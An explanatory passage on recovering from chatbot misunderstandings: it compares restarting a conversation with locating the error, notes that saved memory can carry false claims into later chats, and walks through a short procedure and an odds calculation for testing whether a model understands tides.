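Restarting a conversation throws away useful information along with the errors. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tested this in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* with a guessing game similar to Twenty Questions. After a wrong guess, a model that started again needed about 42 more exchanges on average to reach the answer. Their method, which looks for the misunderstanding and removes or checks it, needed about eight. The restarted model kept only the fact that its last guess was wrong. A user can avoid most of this loss by copying the important facts into the new conversation. In a separate test on tasks such as finding a hotel, where the lost details were easy to ask for again, restarting took 3.2 exchanges and their method took 2.6.

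The right first message depends on its purpose. The blogger atzeus, in *Why arguing with a confused LLM makes things worse*, suggests starting again and pointing out what misled the model before. If the sailor is planning a trip, he or she could sensibly write, "There are two high tides a day here, so the next one after 6:00 is this evening." But that message would ruin a test of what the model knows, because it gives away the answer.

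The problem may also carry over to a new conversation if the product saves notes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), false claims users made in one chat caused failures in later ones. Correcting the stored notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation.

### Without repeated runs

Few people will run a question 60 times, but a user can get much of the benefit in about five minutes:

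1. Correct the model once, giving the right fact and the reason for it.
2. If the mistake returns, open a new conversation with memory and web search off, and ask the original question in neutral words.
3. In two more new conversations, ask questions that apply the idea, such as the ones about the low tide and the harbour with one high tide a day.
4. Compare the answers with an outside source.

Suppose the model gets all three questions right. Three answers are weaker evidence than the full set of tests, so the sailor might assume that this would happen with probability 0.2 if the model didn't understand tides and 0.7 if it did. The odds would then be

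2 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.57

The chance that the model doesn't understand tides would fall from 67% to 36%. One wrong answer out of three would be harder to interpret, and she should ask that question again before deciding. Whatever the result, she should take her sailing time from a published tide table.
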